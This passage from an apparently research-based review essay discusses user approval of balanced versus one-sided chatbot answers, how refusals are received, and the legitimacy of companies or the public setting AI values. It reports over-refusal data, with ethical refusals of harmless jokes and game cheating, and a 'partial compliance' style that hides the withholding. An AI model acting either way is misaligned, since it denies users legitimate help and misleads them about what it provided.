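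Stray and colleagues chose 20 issues on which Americans are closely divided, including abortion, gun control and immigration. For each issue they took ten questions from Reddit posts, some neutral and others angry or partisan. Five models answered in their usual way. One of them, GPT 5.4, also wrote an answer from each side's perspective and a balanced answer. The balanced answer had a short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence acknowledging tradeoffs and reasonable disagreement.

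The researchers recruited 7,434 Americans online. Each participant gave their position on four issues and rated one answer on each, without knowing which model had written it. The table shows how much they agreed with the statement "I approve of this AI response", on a scale from 0 (strong disagreement) to 1 (strong agreement).

| Answer | Approval from the more conservative side | Approval from the more liberal side |
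|---|---|---|
| GPT, written from the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT, written from the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT, usual answer | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Claude, usual answer | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini, usual answer | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Llama, usual answer | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Grok, usual answer | 0.60 | 0.61 |

The two sides approved of Grok's usual answers almost equally, but both approved of the balanced answers more, which shows why the researchers' definition of neutrality needs the frontier. The balanced answer came closest to that definition on 60 percent of the issues, and no other kind of answer did so on more than 15 percent.

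On each side, approval was about 0.06 points lower, or roughly 8 percent, for a balanced answer than for one that took the participant's side. It was a further 0.21 points or so lower for an answer that took the opposing side. If users are evenly split, a one-sided answer therefore averages about 0.61 and a balanced answer about 0.68. A score of 0.75 corresponds to "agree", so the average participant was somewhere between indifference and mild approval.

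The result fits the prediction that people will accept balanced answers on contested questions. It also bears on the worked example of a thousand users asking about abortion. One version of that example assumed that relativists object even to moral stances they share. If many people reacted that way, one-sided answers should have been unpopular even among participants who agreed with them, but participants liked the one-sided answers they agreed with best. It now looks more realistic to assume that relativists object mainly to verdicts they disagree with. The test is indirect, because the study did not measure participants' views on moral truth, and an essay in favor of carbon taxes makes a weaker claim on everyone than "abortion is wrong" does.

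The closing sentence about reasonable disagreement may also have helped. In experiments by Moss et al., listeners saw a speaker as more tolerant if he said that both sides could be correct, and participants in this study may have taken the closing sentence similarly. This study cannot show how a balanced answer would do if it presented both cases and then said that one must be mistaken.

### Objections to hearing both sides

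Some issues showed larger losses than the average over all 20. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26 percent lower for a balanced answer than for one that took their side. On moving police funding to social services, liberals' approval was 14 percent lower. These figures are rough, because about 186 people rated each kind of answer on each issue and only some of them were on the side in question. Stray and colleagues attribute the large drops to people disapproving of the other side being included at all. That is plausible, but abortion opponents may have found the paragraph arguing for their own view weak.

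If the researchers are right, the drop on abortion looks like the reaction predicted for objectivists, who should find it evasive to present a wrong answer alongside the right one. Objectivists may well be more common among abortion's opponents, but strong feelings could cause the same drop among people who think the question has no correct answer.

One participant liked that a balanced answer about taxing the wealthy "did not favor either viewpoint". Another objected to a balanced answer about school vouchers, saying "there are not two sides of this coin or other perspectives to consider". School vouchers are an ordinary policy dispute in the United States, so a user can find balance absurd even on a question that society has not settled. Such complaints were uncommon. Only 4 percent of balanced answers got very low ratings overall, compared with 14 percent of one-sided ones.

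Stray and colleagues also asked whether each answer was fair, which sounds closer to perceived legitimacy than approval does. On average, people rated a balanced answer at most 2 percent less fair than one that took their own side, so they saw nothing especially unfair about hearing only their own side. Ratings of approval, bias, fairness and inclusion were so closely correlated that the researchers treat them as measures of a single attitude, which depends partly on participants' politics. The fairness ratings are therefore weak evidence of whether people think a model is entitled to take a side.

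### Perceived slant

Stray and colleagues describe a second approach, in which Westwood and colleagues (2025) asked participants whether models' answers favored Democrats or Republicans and found a liberal slant. Poole-Dayan and colleagues used a third approach in a study with 1,208 participants, counting how many of the views within the range of acceptable public debate an answer includes.

An answer can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. A refusal, for example, may have no political slant and still leave both sides dissatisfied. Adding another perspective always improves an answer on the third measure, but it also makes the answer longer and may annoy people who reject that perspective.

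The approval figures also suggest that the usual answers of every model except Grok leaned liberal. The lean was largest for GPT, at 0.12 points, even though OpenAI's rules require its models to be neutral on such issues. A general dislike of AI among conservatives can't explain the gap, because participants did not know which model they were rating, and both sides gave almost equal approval to balanced answers from the same GPT model.

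The direction of the lean depended on the issue. On school vouchers and on whether the First Amendment should protect hate speech, most models' usual answers did better with conservatives. The same person can therefore see a model as neutral on one topic and partisan on another. One participant complained that Claude called the opposing view of birthright citizenship "deeply difficult to defend", which clearly reads as taking a side.

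### Five ways of answering a risky request

Refusals usually arise in different situations from balanced answers. Often the user has asked for help with a task, and the model declines because the task might cause harm. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one that surveyed religious Americans, tested five ways of responding. The table lists them from best to worst received.

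| Response | What the model does | Effect on participants |
|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | Answers the request completely | Best ratings overall |
| Partial compliance | Gives vague, general information without saying that it is holding anything back | Less than half the damage of a direct refusal on positive ratings such as satisfaction |
| Refusal with an explanation | Declines and gives a reason | In between, with relatively good ratings for transparency |
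| Redirection | Declines and offers safer, related information | In between, and slightly worse than an explanation |
| Direct refusal | Declines in a few words | Worst, especially for helpfulness, satisfaction and willingness to use the model again |

The 480 American participants each judged eight exchanges. In one, the user asks for classic jokes. Some participants imagined being a humorist compiling a light-hearted coffee-table book, and others imagined wanting jokes to use against certain groups of people. Participants then read a reply that GPT-4o had written in advance and rated it on seven-point scales.

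The imagined motive made little difference to the ratings overall. The match between the reply and participants' expectations mattered most. However, participants rated that match in the same survey, so their answers may partly reflect how much they liked the reply. Participants also preferred full compliance when playing someone with bad intentions, but they were only playing a role, and the jokes would not have hurt a real person.

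Participants also judged how appropriately the model had handled the ethics of the request. This is closer to perceived legitimacy than satisfaction is, but the judgments varied mostly with what the model had done and whether participants had expected it. Zheng, Hu and colleagues conclude that people's ethical judgments of a model are not fixed and that its behavior shapes them. If so, users may come to see refusals as proper once they are used to them, a change that a study of single exchanges could not detect.

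The researchers say partial compliance creates an "illusion of compliance", so it may have been popular partly because people did not notice the refusal. Someone who has not noticed a refusal cannot judge whether the model was entitled to refuse. Partial compliance is also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's 2025 rule that a model should not mislead people by deliberately withholding information that would materially change their understanding.

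### Refusals on Chatbot Arena

Experiments like this one use invented requests. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, instead used records from Chatbot Arena, a website where people enter a request, see answers from two models and pick the better one or declare a tie. Pasch took 49,938 comparisons, each with a single request, and trained a classifier to sort the answers. On a test set, its labels matched the hand-made ones 88 percent of the time.

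Pasch distinguishes ethical refusals, which concern safety, legality or appropriateness, from technical refusals, such as a reply that the model has no access to current gold prices. He also separates refusals from disclaimers, in which the model states a reservation but still tries to help.

| Answer | Won | Lost | Tied | Won against an ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 36% | 33% | 31% | not reported |
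| Ethical disclaimer | 38% | 34% | 28% | 27% |
| Technical disclaimer | 30% | 39% | 31% | 25% |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 46% | 39% | 13% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 51% | 41% | 4% |

Pasch then adjusted for which models were competing, the length of their answers and how closely those answers matched the request. An ethical refusal lowered the chance of winning by 37 percentage points and a technical refusal by 21. An ethical disclaimer lowered it by only 7 points and a technical one by about 10. Since ethical disclaimers did no worse than technical ones, users don't seem to resent mainly that a machine brings up ethics. They seem to mind losing the answer far more than hearing a reservation about it.

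The reason ethical refusals did worse than technical ones is less clear. Pasch suggests that ethical refusals can seem patronizing because they imply a judgment about the user. Another possible reason is that a technical refusal is sometimes the best answer available. If one model declines because it has no access to today's gold price and the other invents a figure, a sensible user may prefer the refusal. An ethical refusal rarely has that advantage when the other model has written the joke or story the user wanted.

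Users were somewhat more forgiving when a request was clearly objectionable. Ethical refusals won 11 percent of the time when an automated filter had flagged the request as potentially harmful, and 7 percent when it had not. The filter had not flagged 70 percent of the requests that models refused on ethical grounds. These unflagged requests included ones about light-hearted jokes and cheating in video games. Longer refusals also did better, by about 9 points per standard deviation of length, perhaps because they gave reasons or offered alternatives.

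These records show which answer people preferred, not whether they thought a model was entitled to refuse. Someone who wants help cheating may vote for the model that helps while thinking the other was entitled to decline. A user may also vote for a polite refusal because the rival answer was nonsense, but still resent being refused. Pasch acknowledges that wins and losses don't show why people prefer an answer, and that the website's users may not resemble the wider public.

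### Refusals that cite policy or ethics

Whether a refusal takes a moral stance depends on the reason the model gives. Suppose a terminally ill woman in Oregon, where assisted dying is legal, asks a model to help her write a letter requesting it. The model might reply that its guidelines do not allow it to help with such letters, or that it will not help because ending a life this way is wrong.

The first reply makes a claim about a company's rules, which the woman can believe whatever she thinks about assisted dying or moral truth. The second makes a moral claim that she did not ask for and presumably rejects, so the predictions about a model that disagrees with its user apply to this reply as much as to an answer in a debate about euthanasia.

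Citing policy does not entirely remove the moral judgment, because someone at the company decided, probably for moral or legal reasons, that the model should not write such letters. The first reply applies that decision without justifying it. The woman still doesn't get her letter, but she may object to the company instead of the model.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) use this distinction in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, a study of how models refuse. In a policy-based refusal, the model places the responsibility on its rules or training. In an ethics-based refusal, it says that something is wrong with the requested act and so implicitly endorses that judgment as its own. The researchers also count bare refusals, which give no reason, and capacity-based refusals, in which the model claims to be unable to help.

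Each of 16 models received 200 harmful requests, and the models refused in 77 percent of cases. They cited ethics in 70 percent of these refusals, policy in 6 percent and a lack of capacity in 1 percent, and gave no reason in the other 23 percent. The models differed widely. Claude Opus 4.6 cited ethics in 92 percent of its refusals, while the older GPT-4o gave no reason in 92 percent of its refusals. Another model coded the responses and agreed with human coders on the reason for 72 of 77 refusals.

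The 70 percent figure overstates how often models make moral claims, because Li and colleagues count any refusal that cites harm or illegality as ethics-based. A model that refuses to explain how to pick a lock because burglary is illegal has stated a legal fact. In the Oregon case, a reply that such letters can endanger patients under pressure from their families would also count as ethics-based, and some supporters of assisted dying would find that concern reasonable.

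Most of the requests were also for help with things like violent crime, which nearly everyone condemns. A refusal that calls such an act wrong contradicts few users' moral views, including those of objectivists. Requests are more sensitive when people disagree about the act or when the user is vulnerable. Even when the topic was suicide or self-harm, about 40 percent of refusals described the request or the act as wrong.

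OpenAI's 2025 rules include an example of the same distinction. A user asks why the model won't help write erotica. OpenAI approves of a reply that cites company policy and adds that the policy may change, and rejects one that argues for the restriction. OpenAI also says that prohibiting content does not imply that the model supports the prohibition. Policy-based refusals were rare in the sample, though the requests in it were more dangerous than one for help with a married couple's erotica.

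Li and colleagues worry that ethics-based refusals may leave people feeling ashamed or provoked, but they studied only what models wrote, not how users reacted. The Chatbot Arena records do not isolate reactions to such refusals either. Pasch's example of an ethical refusal is "I'm sorry, I cannot help with that request", in reply to a question about hacking a computer. Li and colleagues would class this as a bare refusal. Pasch's ethical category can therefore include refusals that cite ethics, cite policy or give no reason, so its 8 percent win rate does not show which kind users dislike most.

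Refusals have also changed since many of those votes. Models released by OpenAI and Anthropic in early 2024 apologized in more than 90 percent of their refusals, while those released by early 2026 did so in at most 4 percent. Users may react differently to a firm statement that something is wrong than to the older apologies.

### Neutral answers to questions that seem settled

The balanced-approval study covered only issues on which the public is divided, so it does not test the prediction that neutrality will look evasive on grave wrongs. A high score for a balanced answer about carbon taxes is no reason to expect a high score for one about slavery. At least among people, neutrality on such matters can count against a person, as it did in the study by Ruttan and her coauthors for a coworker who stayed neutral about a sexual harassment complaint.

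The study's definition of neutrality also fits such questions badly. If it gave equal weight to the few people who defend slavery and to everyone else, a neutral answer would have to please both groups equally. Stray and colleagues avoid this by limiting the definition to controversial issues, and they mention a version that accounts for how many people are on each side. But someone still has to decide which issues are controversial, and a well-balanced answer will not satisfy a user who thinks that decision is wrong.

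Under OpenAI's 2025 rules, a model should rarely give a neutral answer about slavery. Users are more likely to get a neutral answer they find absurd on a question like abortion, which OpenAI treats as contested but some users consider settled. The conservatives in the abortion results may have been such users. To find out, researchers would have to ask each participant which side they are on, whether the question has a correct answer, and how obvious that answer is.

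The predictions about refusals have even weaker support, because they concern users who ask for a moral judgment and don't get one, while the refusal studies deal almost entirely with requests for information, jokes or instructions. A user who is refused a joke doesn't get what they wanted, but one who asks whether abortion is wrong and learns that the model stays out of such questions can still find the arguments elsewhere. They may even approve, as listeners mostly did when a colleague opted out of a discussion about immigration.

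Neither study of how users react to refusals recorded the users' views about moral truth. The finding that people dislike direct refusals therefore cannot show whether objectivists dislike them more than relativists do, or whether either group would prefer a model that cites company policy to one that tells users they are wrong.

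## Surveys and experiments on who may set an AI model's values

A user who dislikes a model's answer about assisted dying may object to the answer itself or to a company deciding how the model answers. One common response to the second objection is to let the public help write the model's rules, in the hope that people will tolerate rules they dislike if a fair process produced them.

### Fair procedures and unwelcome outcomes

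Psychologists call this the fair process effect. Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996), in *An Integrative Framework for Explaining Reactions to Decisions*, reviewed 45 independent samples and found that the fairness of a procedure matters more to people when the outcome is bad for them. For example, employees who are denied a raise will care more about how the manager decided than employees who get one.

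In law and politics, people's reactions to a decision depend partly on whether they see the institution as legitimate and the procedure as fair. *Why do people accept public policies they oppose?* (Gibson, Caldeira and Spence, 2005) reports an experiment within a national survey of Americans. People accepted a decision they objected to more readily when they saw the institution behind it as legitimate, and the Supreme Court benefited from this more than Congress did. In an experiment by Ansems, Van den Bos and Mak (2023), participants who experienced a fair procedure trusted judges more and were less inclined to protest against the ruling. The effect on trust was weaker, and not statistically significant, among participants who blamed the outcome of their case on outside causes.

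In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) cite the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who argues that developers should look for principles that people widely regard as fair, rather than try to find the true moral theory and program it into machines. Huang and her coauthors add that people who disagree with the principles may still be happy with the results of a fair process. If that is right, a company could win acceptance for its model's values without settling whether moral questions have correct answers.

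### Moral mandates

Skitka and Houston (2001), in *When Due Process Is of No Consequence*, doubted that the fair process effect holds when people have a moral mandate, meaning a strong view, based on moral conviction, about what the outcome must be. They tested this with criminal trials. In a preliminary survey, 61 students agreed strongly that justice requires courts to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. The students were neutral about tolerating some guilty people going free because nobody can prove their guilt.

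Another 136 students read a newspaper account of a man on trial for murdering a young couple. In some versions the man had bragged to friends about the killings, in others somebody else had, and in the rest people who knew the case disagreed about his guilt. The versions also differed in whether the detective lied or told the truth when he asked a magistrate for a search warrant, and in whether the court convicted or acquitted the man.

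Whether the verdict matched the man's guilt explained 41 percent of the variation in how fair the students thought the outcome was, while the procedure explained 3 percent. The procedure seemed to matter only when the man's guilt was unclear. In that case, students rated the outcome at 1.04 on a scale from -4 to +4 if the detective had been honest and at -0.41 if he had lied, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance.

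The students noticed the lie and rated the process as less fair because of it, but they gave the lie little weight when they judged the outcome. They also rated the procedure lower when it led to the wrong verdict, even if the procedure was proper.

A lie about a warrant might be too mild an offense to matter much next to a wrongful conviction, so Skitka and Houston tried a more extreme one. In their next experiment, 123 students read either that the court had convicted the man and the state had executed him, or that a victim's father had shot him on the way into the courthouse. Students who knew the man was guilty thought his death was about equally fair in both cases. Students who did not know whether he was guilty rated its fairness at 0.35 when he was executed after a trial and -1.29 when the father shot him. Each group had only about 20 students, so the experiment could have missed a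 modest preference for giving a guilty man a trial.

Studies of real disputes had similar results. Skitka and Houston describe a national survey about Elián González, a five-year-old Cuban boy whose relatives in Miami fought to keep him from returning to his father. The strength of people's moral convictions about where he should live predicted whether they later accepted the outcome and thought it fair. Their earlier opinion of how fairly the government was handling the case did not significantly improve the prediction. Similarly, in the Supreme Court study on assisted suicide, moral conviction mattered more than the Court's prior legitimacy.

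In both of those surveys, people gave their final judgments after they knew the outcome. Wisneski, Lytle and Skitka (2009) instead asked 727 Americans how much they trusted the Supreme Court to rule on physician-assisted suicide. *Gut Reactions* reports that people with stronger moral convictions on the issue trusted the Court less, while more religious people trusted it more. Such trust is closer to perceived legitimacy than a reaction to a verdict is, because it concerns who should decide. The findings also suggest that moral conviction and religion, which both tend to go with objectivist answers, can affect trust in an authority in opposite directions.

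Mullen and Nadler (2008) found that anger at a verdict can affect unrelated behavior. Participants who read about a verdict that violated their strong moral convictions were less willing to accept it and more likely to keep a pen the experimenters had lent them.

In *Does Moral Conviction Really Override Concerns About Procedural Justice?* (2008), Napier and Tyler challenged the moral mandate finding, arguing that fair procedures still matter to people with strong convictions. Defenders of the finding reply that people's opinion of a procedure before a decision has little or no effect on whether they accept the decision, though it sometimes predicts their opinion of the procedure afterwards. Much of the evidence comes from Skitka and her collaborators. The safer conclusion is that strong conviction weakens the fair process effect rather than eliminating it.

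### Consulting the public about a model's values

If the finding carries over to AI, public consultation should work best on questions people regard as open. For example, if a company lets a representative group of citizens decide how its model will talk about assisted dying, someone who is undecided may accept the group's decision. A hospice nurse who is sure that assisted dying is killing probably won't, and she may look for flaws in how the company chose the group.

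This prediction is an inference, and it concerns conviction rather than objectivism. In the trial experiments, every student presumably believed there was a fact about who committed the murders, and the procedure mattered to those who did not know that fact. An objectivist who is unsure about assisted dying might likewise be content to leave the matter to a fair process, while a relativist with strong feelings might not. Whether people think they already have the correct answer may therefore matter more than whether they think one exists.

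A chatbot's values are also less consequential than a murder verdict, and people can often switch to another chatbot. The nurse might therefore object less strongly than the studies of trials suggest, unless her hospital requires her to use the model.

Collective Constitutional AI was an early attempt at such a consultation. In 2023, researchers from Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked 1,002 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. The sample was representative by age, gender, income and region, except that the researchers excluded people who had never heard of generative AI. Participants cast 38,252 votes. Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense, and irrelevant or offensive proposals, which left 275 statements.

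To choose among the statements, the researchers sorted voters into two groups, each made up of people with similar opinions. They scored each statement by multiplying the share who agreed in one group by the share who agreed in the other. A statement that 90 percent of each group supported would score 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. A statement with 95 percent support in one group and 60 percent in the other would score 0.57. The cutoff was about 0.72, so a statement with equal support in both groups needed about 85 percent in each.

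This rule protects the smaller group from the larger, but it also removes the contested proposals, where a fair process would have had to persuade the losing side to accept the result. The exercise mostly identified rules that nearly everyone already accepted, so it hardly tested the hope that Huang and her coauthors take from Gabriel.

The researchers trained one model on the resulting public constitution and another on Anthropic's own. The two documents shared about half their ideas, and the public one put more weight on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility. The models did equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics, but the public model showed less social bias in all nine categories tested. It also seemed to decline political questions more often, although it was more likely to answer when the evidence was clear. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained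 why scientists think the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer.

Huang and colleagues did not test whether people saw the public model's values as more legitimate. The researchers wrote the first 21 statements, set the cutoff and reworded the winning proposals as instructions, and critics with a strong moral objection to the result could question any of these decisions. The researchers disclose them all, and any similar exercise would involve such decisions.

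*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) comes closer to measuring legitimacy. It describes a process in which participants say which values a model should draw on in a given situation and which of those values are wiser. The researchers compared it with two consultations in the style of Collective Constitutional AI, one of which used the study's abortion scenario. Participants in the new process were more likely to say they trusted it and felt it had captured what they cared about.

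But those participants had just taken part in the process, and most of a model's users never will. The researchers did not ask whether the right people were consulted or how the public would react to a model trained on the results. A participant may also trust the process but reject the model's later answers about abortion.

Interviews in *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026), a study of AI-assisted group decisions, suggest that some people judge the legitimacy of a process by its result. One participant said of a proposal, "when it passed, great; when it fails, I question legitimacy". Others accepted a majority vote whatever the result, or wanted to see who had voted and read a sentence or two on why a proposal had failed. These are individual comments, but they show that both reactions occur in the same kind of process.

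### What surveys ask about AI values

Surveys have asked many more people about AI, but seldom about who may choose a model's values. The proposals in *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) come fairly close to that question. The paper took 65 proposals from earlier deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens answers questions, reads balanced briefings, discusses the issues in small groups and then answers the questions again. Of these, 34 came from a forum on chatbots that Meta ran in 2023.

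Several of the 34 proposals concern whose standards a chatbot should follow. One would have the chatbot explain the tradeoffs on a topic using perspectives from the user's national organizations, whatever those organizations' human rights records. Another adds an exception for perspectives that conflict with fundamental human rights. A third would have chatbots cite local media and national guidance even when these contradict the values of the chatbot's maker. A cultural relativist might prefer the first proposal, while someone who thinks that only some moral questions have correct answers might prefer the second. But people can also support either for practical reasons, and none of the proposals specifies who is entitled to make the rule.

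Hewitt and his coauthors studied how conversations with AI change such opinions. They had 4,088 Americans talk with one of six models about either a set of proposals or, as a control, travel. Average opinions tended to shift in the same direction as in the earlier polls, but only among people who had discussed the proposals. About 44 percent of those who discussed the chatbot proposals said the conversation had changed their views. The conversations with AI did not bring opinions closer together, whereas deliberation in the earlier polls did.

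This complicates public consultation. If people form their opinions about chatbots partly by talking to them, a company's product can influence the public that is supposed to guide it. The six models had similar effects, which makes it less likely that one company was steering opinion its own way but does not rule out an influence they all share.

In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analyzed answers from 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers in 75 countries, who had described in a few sentences, without choosing from a list, the principles an AI model should always follow. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49 percent, while each other value was mentioned by fewer than a quarter of respondents. Some respondents wanted safety restrictions that others rejected.

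Even the people who asked for truthfulness wanted different things, such as claims with sources, expert opinion, or a model that voices unpopular views. The percentages are approximate, because two people coding the same answers agreed only moderately, and someone who did not mention fairness in a few sentences may still want it. Respondents were also asked to imagine instructing the model themselves, so the answers show what people would choose if they had the authority, but not whether they would accept somebody else having it.

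The largest survey is the least directly about legitimacy. *Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026) analyzes provisional World Values Survey data from 40,960 people in 24 country samples, who had said whether AI is good or bad for humanity. It sorts respondents into 11 groups by their other values and social position. The share with a favorable view of AI ranged only from 49.1 to 62.2 percent across the groups, and optimism about science and technology was the best predictor of a favorable view. These answers don't show whether people accept a company choosing an AI's morals, since someone who thinks AI is good for humanity can object to that and someone who fears AI can be glad it has been given morals.

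*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of public attitudes, describes a 2020 American survey in which respondents trusted the military and university researchers most to develop AI, and trusted technology companies more than government institutions. Most people had not yet used a chatbot, and trusting an organization to build AI is different from accepting its moral judgment. Still, the ranking is a reason not to assume that people who distrust companies would rather have a government choose an AI model's values.

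### Two complaints about imposed values

Legal scholars have objected most forcefully to companies setting a model's values. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) criticizes the constitution Anthropic wrote for its model Claude because the document ranks Anthropic above the businesses and people who use the model. The paper proposes moving authority over AI to public institutions, arguing that only democratic authorization can give a model's principles the legitimacy they need. *Public Constitutional AI* (Abiri, 2024) argues that AI systems cannot take part in the public debate through which a community shapes its own values.

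Objectivists and relativists would object to the company for much the same reasons they would object to an unwelcome verdict from its model. An objectivist would say that the company taught the model a moral mistake, and a relativist would say that it applied its own standards to everyone. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale cite the researcher Kush Varshney, who makes a version of the relativist complaint when he accuses developers of passing off their own values as universal. An objectivist can share that worry if the values are only the developers' prejudices.

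The table shows how fully each of four remedies would answer each complaint. Its entries follow from the definitions of objectivism and relativism, and nobody appears to have tested them on users.

| Remedy | Objectivist: "the model teaches a mistake" | Relativist: "the model speaks for everyone" |
|---|---|---|
| Users choose the model's values | Fails, because the model will repeat other users' mistakes back to them | Works for an individual relativist, but a cultural relativist may want the society's standards instead |
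| The public helps to write the rules | Works if the objectivist is unsure of the answer or expects the public to get it right | Works for a cultural relativist whose own society took part, but an individual relativist can still lose the vote |
| The company discloses the values it chose | Helps users to allow for the mistake but does not correct it | Mostly works, because the verdict no longer passes for everyone's |
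| The model takes no stance | Stops the model from spreading the mistake but leaves the right answer unsaid | Works, provided the model does not apply the same values by refusing requests |

The relativist's and the objectivist's complaints differ most clearly when users can choose a model's values. This gives an individual relativist nearly everything she could ask for, but an objectivist may think it makes matters worse. If a model tells each user that their own view of slavery is right, the company no longer imposes its own values, but it endorses every user's view.

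Some researchers propose letting users choose a model's values within limits that a community sets. This should suit the many people who are metaethical pluralists, but they will disagree about where to set the limits, just as they disagree about which questions a model should treat as contested.

Seeking public input on a model's values leaves open which public to ask. A thousand Americans cannot speak for a user in Jakarta, and a cultural relativist there would have as much reason to object to a constitution based on those Americans' votes as to Anthropic's. An objectivist might care more about whether the voters are right than about where they live.

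Disclosure is easier, and some evidence suggests that people respond to it. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* describes a 2023 Swiss study in which certification labels made people more willing to trust and use AI. But such labels could also make people less wary of a system's moral views, which would defeat the purpose of disclosing them.

### What popular opinion can establish

Even if better surveys found that most people accept objectivism, which philosophers often call moral realism, or that most accept relativism, that would not show that the majority view is true. Hopster points out that many people once believed in witches. A company therefore could not justify neutrality on abortion by citing the many Americans who say that both sides can be right.

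Some moral realists argue from ordinary moral thought. David Enoch, for example, notes that people seem to assume that only one side of a moral disagreement can be right, and that if eating meat is wrong, it would be wrong even if nobody had ever noticed. He thinks realism fits these assumptions best and should therefore be the default view.

Hopster sets out this kind of argument in three steps and disputes each one. The first is that ordinary moral thought is committed to objective truth, but in surveys the commitment varies with the topic and with who disagrees. The second is that realism justifies that commitment best, but some antirealist theories are also meant to account for it. The third is that a theory of morality ought to vindicate what people ordinarily think. Hopster sees no obvious reason to require this of moral theories, since nobody expects physicists to vindicate popular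 ideas about how particles behave.

Realists' best reply is that the surveys record quick reactions, whereas their claim is about what competent speakers would accept after reflection. This reply has some force because participants have trouble understanding the questions. Hopster answers that some evidence suggests patterns in people's first reactions to philosophical questions survive reflection, and that philosophers who have studied moral objectivity for years still disagree about it. Pölzler and Wright's participants mostly rejected objectivism after training in the distinctions, which also counts somewhat against the reply. If surveys can't show what people are committed to, realists can't cite objectivist answers as support either.

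Another reply is that words can refer to things whose nature their users do not understand. People talked about water for thousands of years before anyone knew it was H₂O, and "wrong" might likewise refer to an objective property whatever its users believe. This would protect realism from the surveys, but only by making popular opinion about moral truth irrelevant, so realists could no longer cite ordinary thought as support for their view.

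Public acceptance also does not show that a company is entitled to choose a model's values. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) equates legitimacy with an audience's recognition of it, which helps explain why people resist AI but cannot establish whether they are right to resist it. Similarly, the students thought the father's shooting of a guilty man was about as fair as the man's execution, but their judgment did not give the father a right to shoot him.

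Users might accept a company's choice of values because they share those values, don't know that anyone chose them, or have only similar chatbots to choose from. Someone who believes in government by consent could reply that acceptance still helps make authority rightful. That is plausible if people know what they are accepting and can refuse it or later withdraw their consent. A high approval rating in a survey does not establish any of those conditions, and a low one does not prove that a company acted wrongly. For example, most citizens of a slaveholding society might deny that a company had any right to make its model tell them slavery is wrong.
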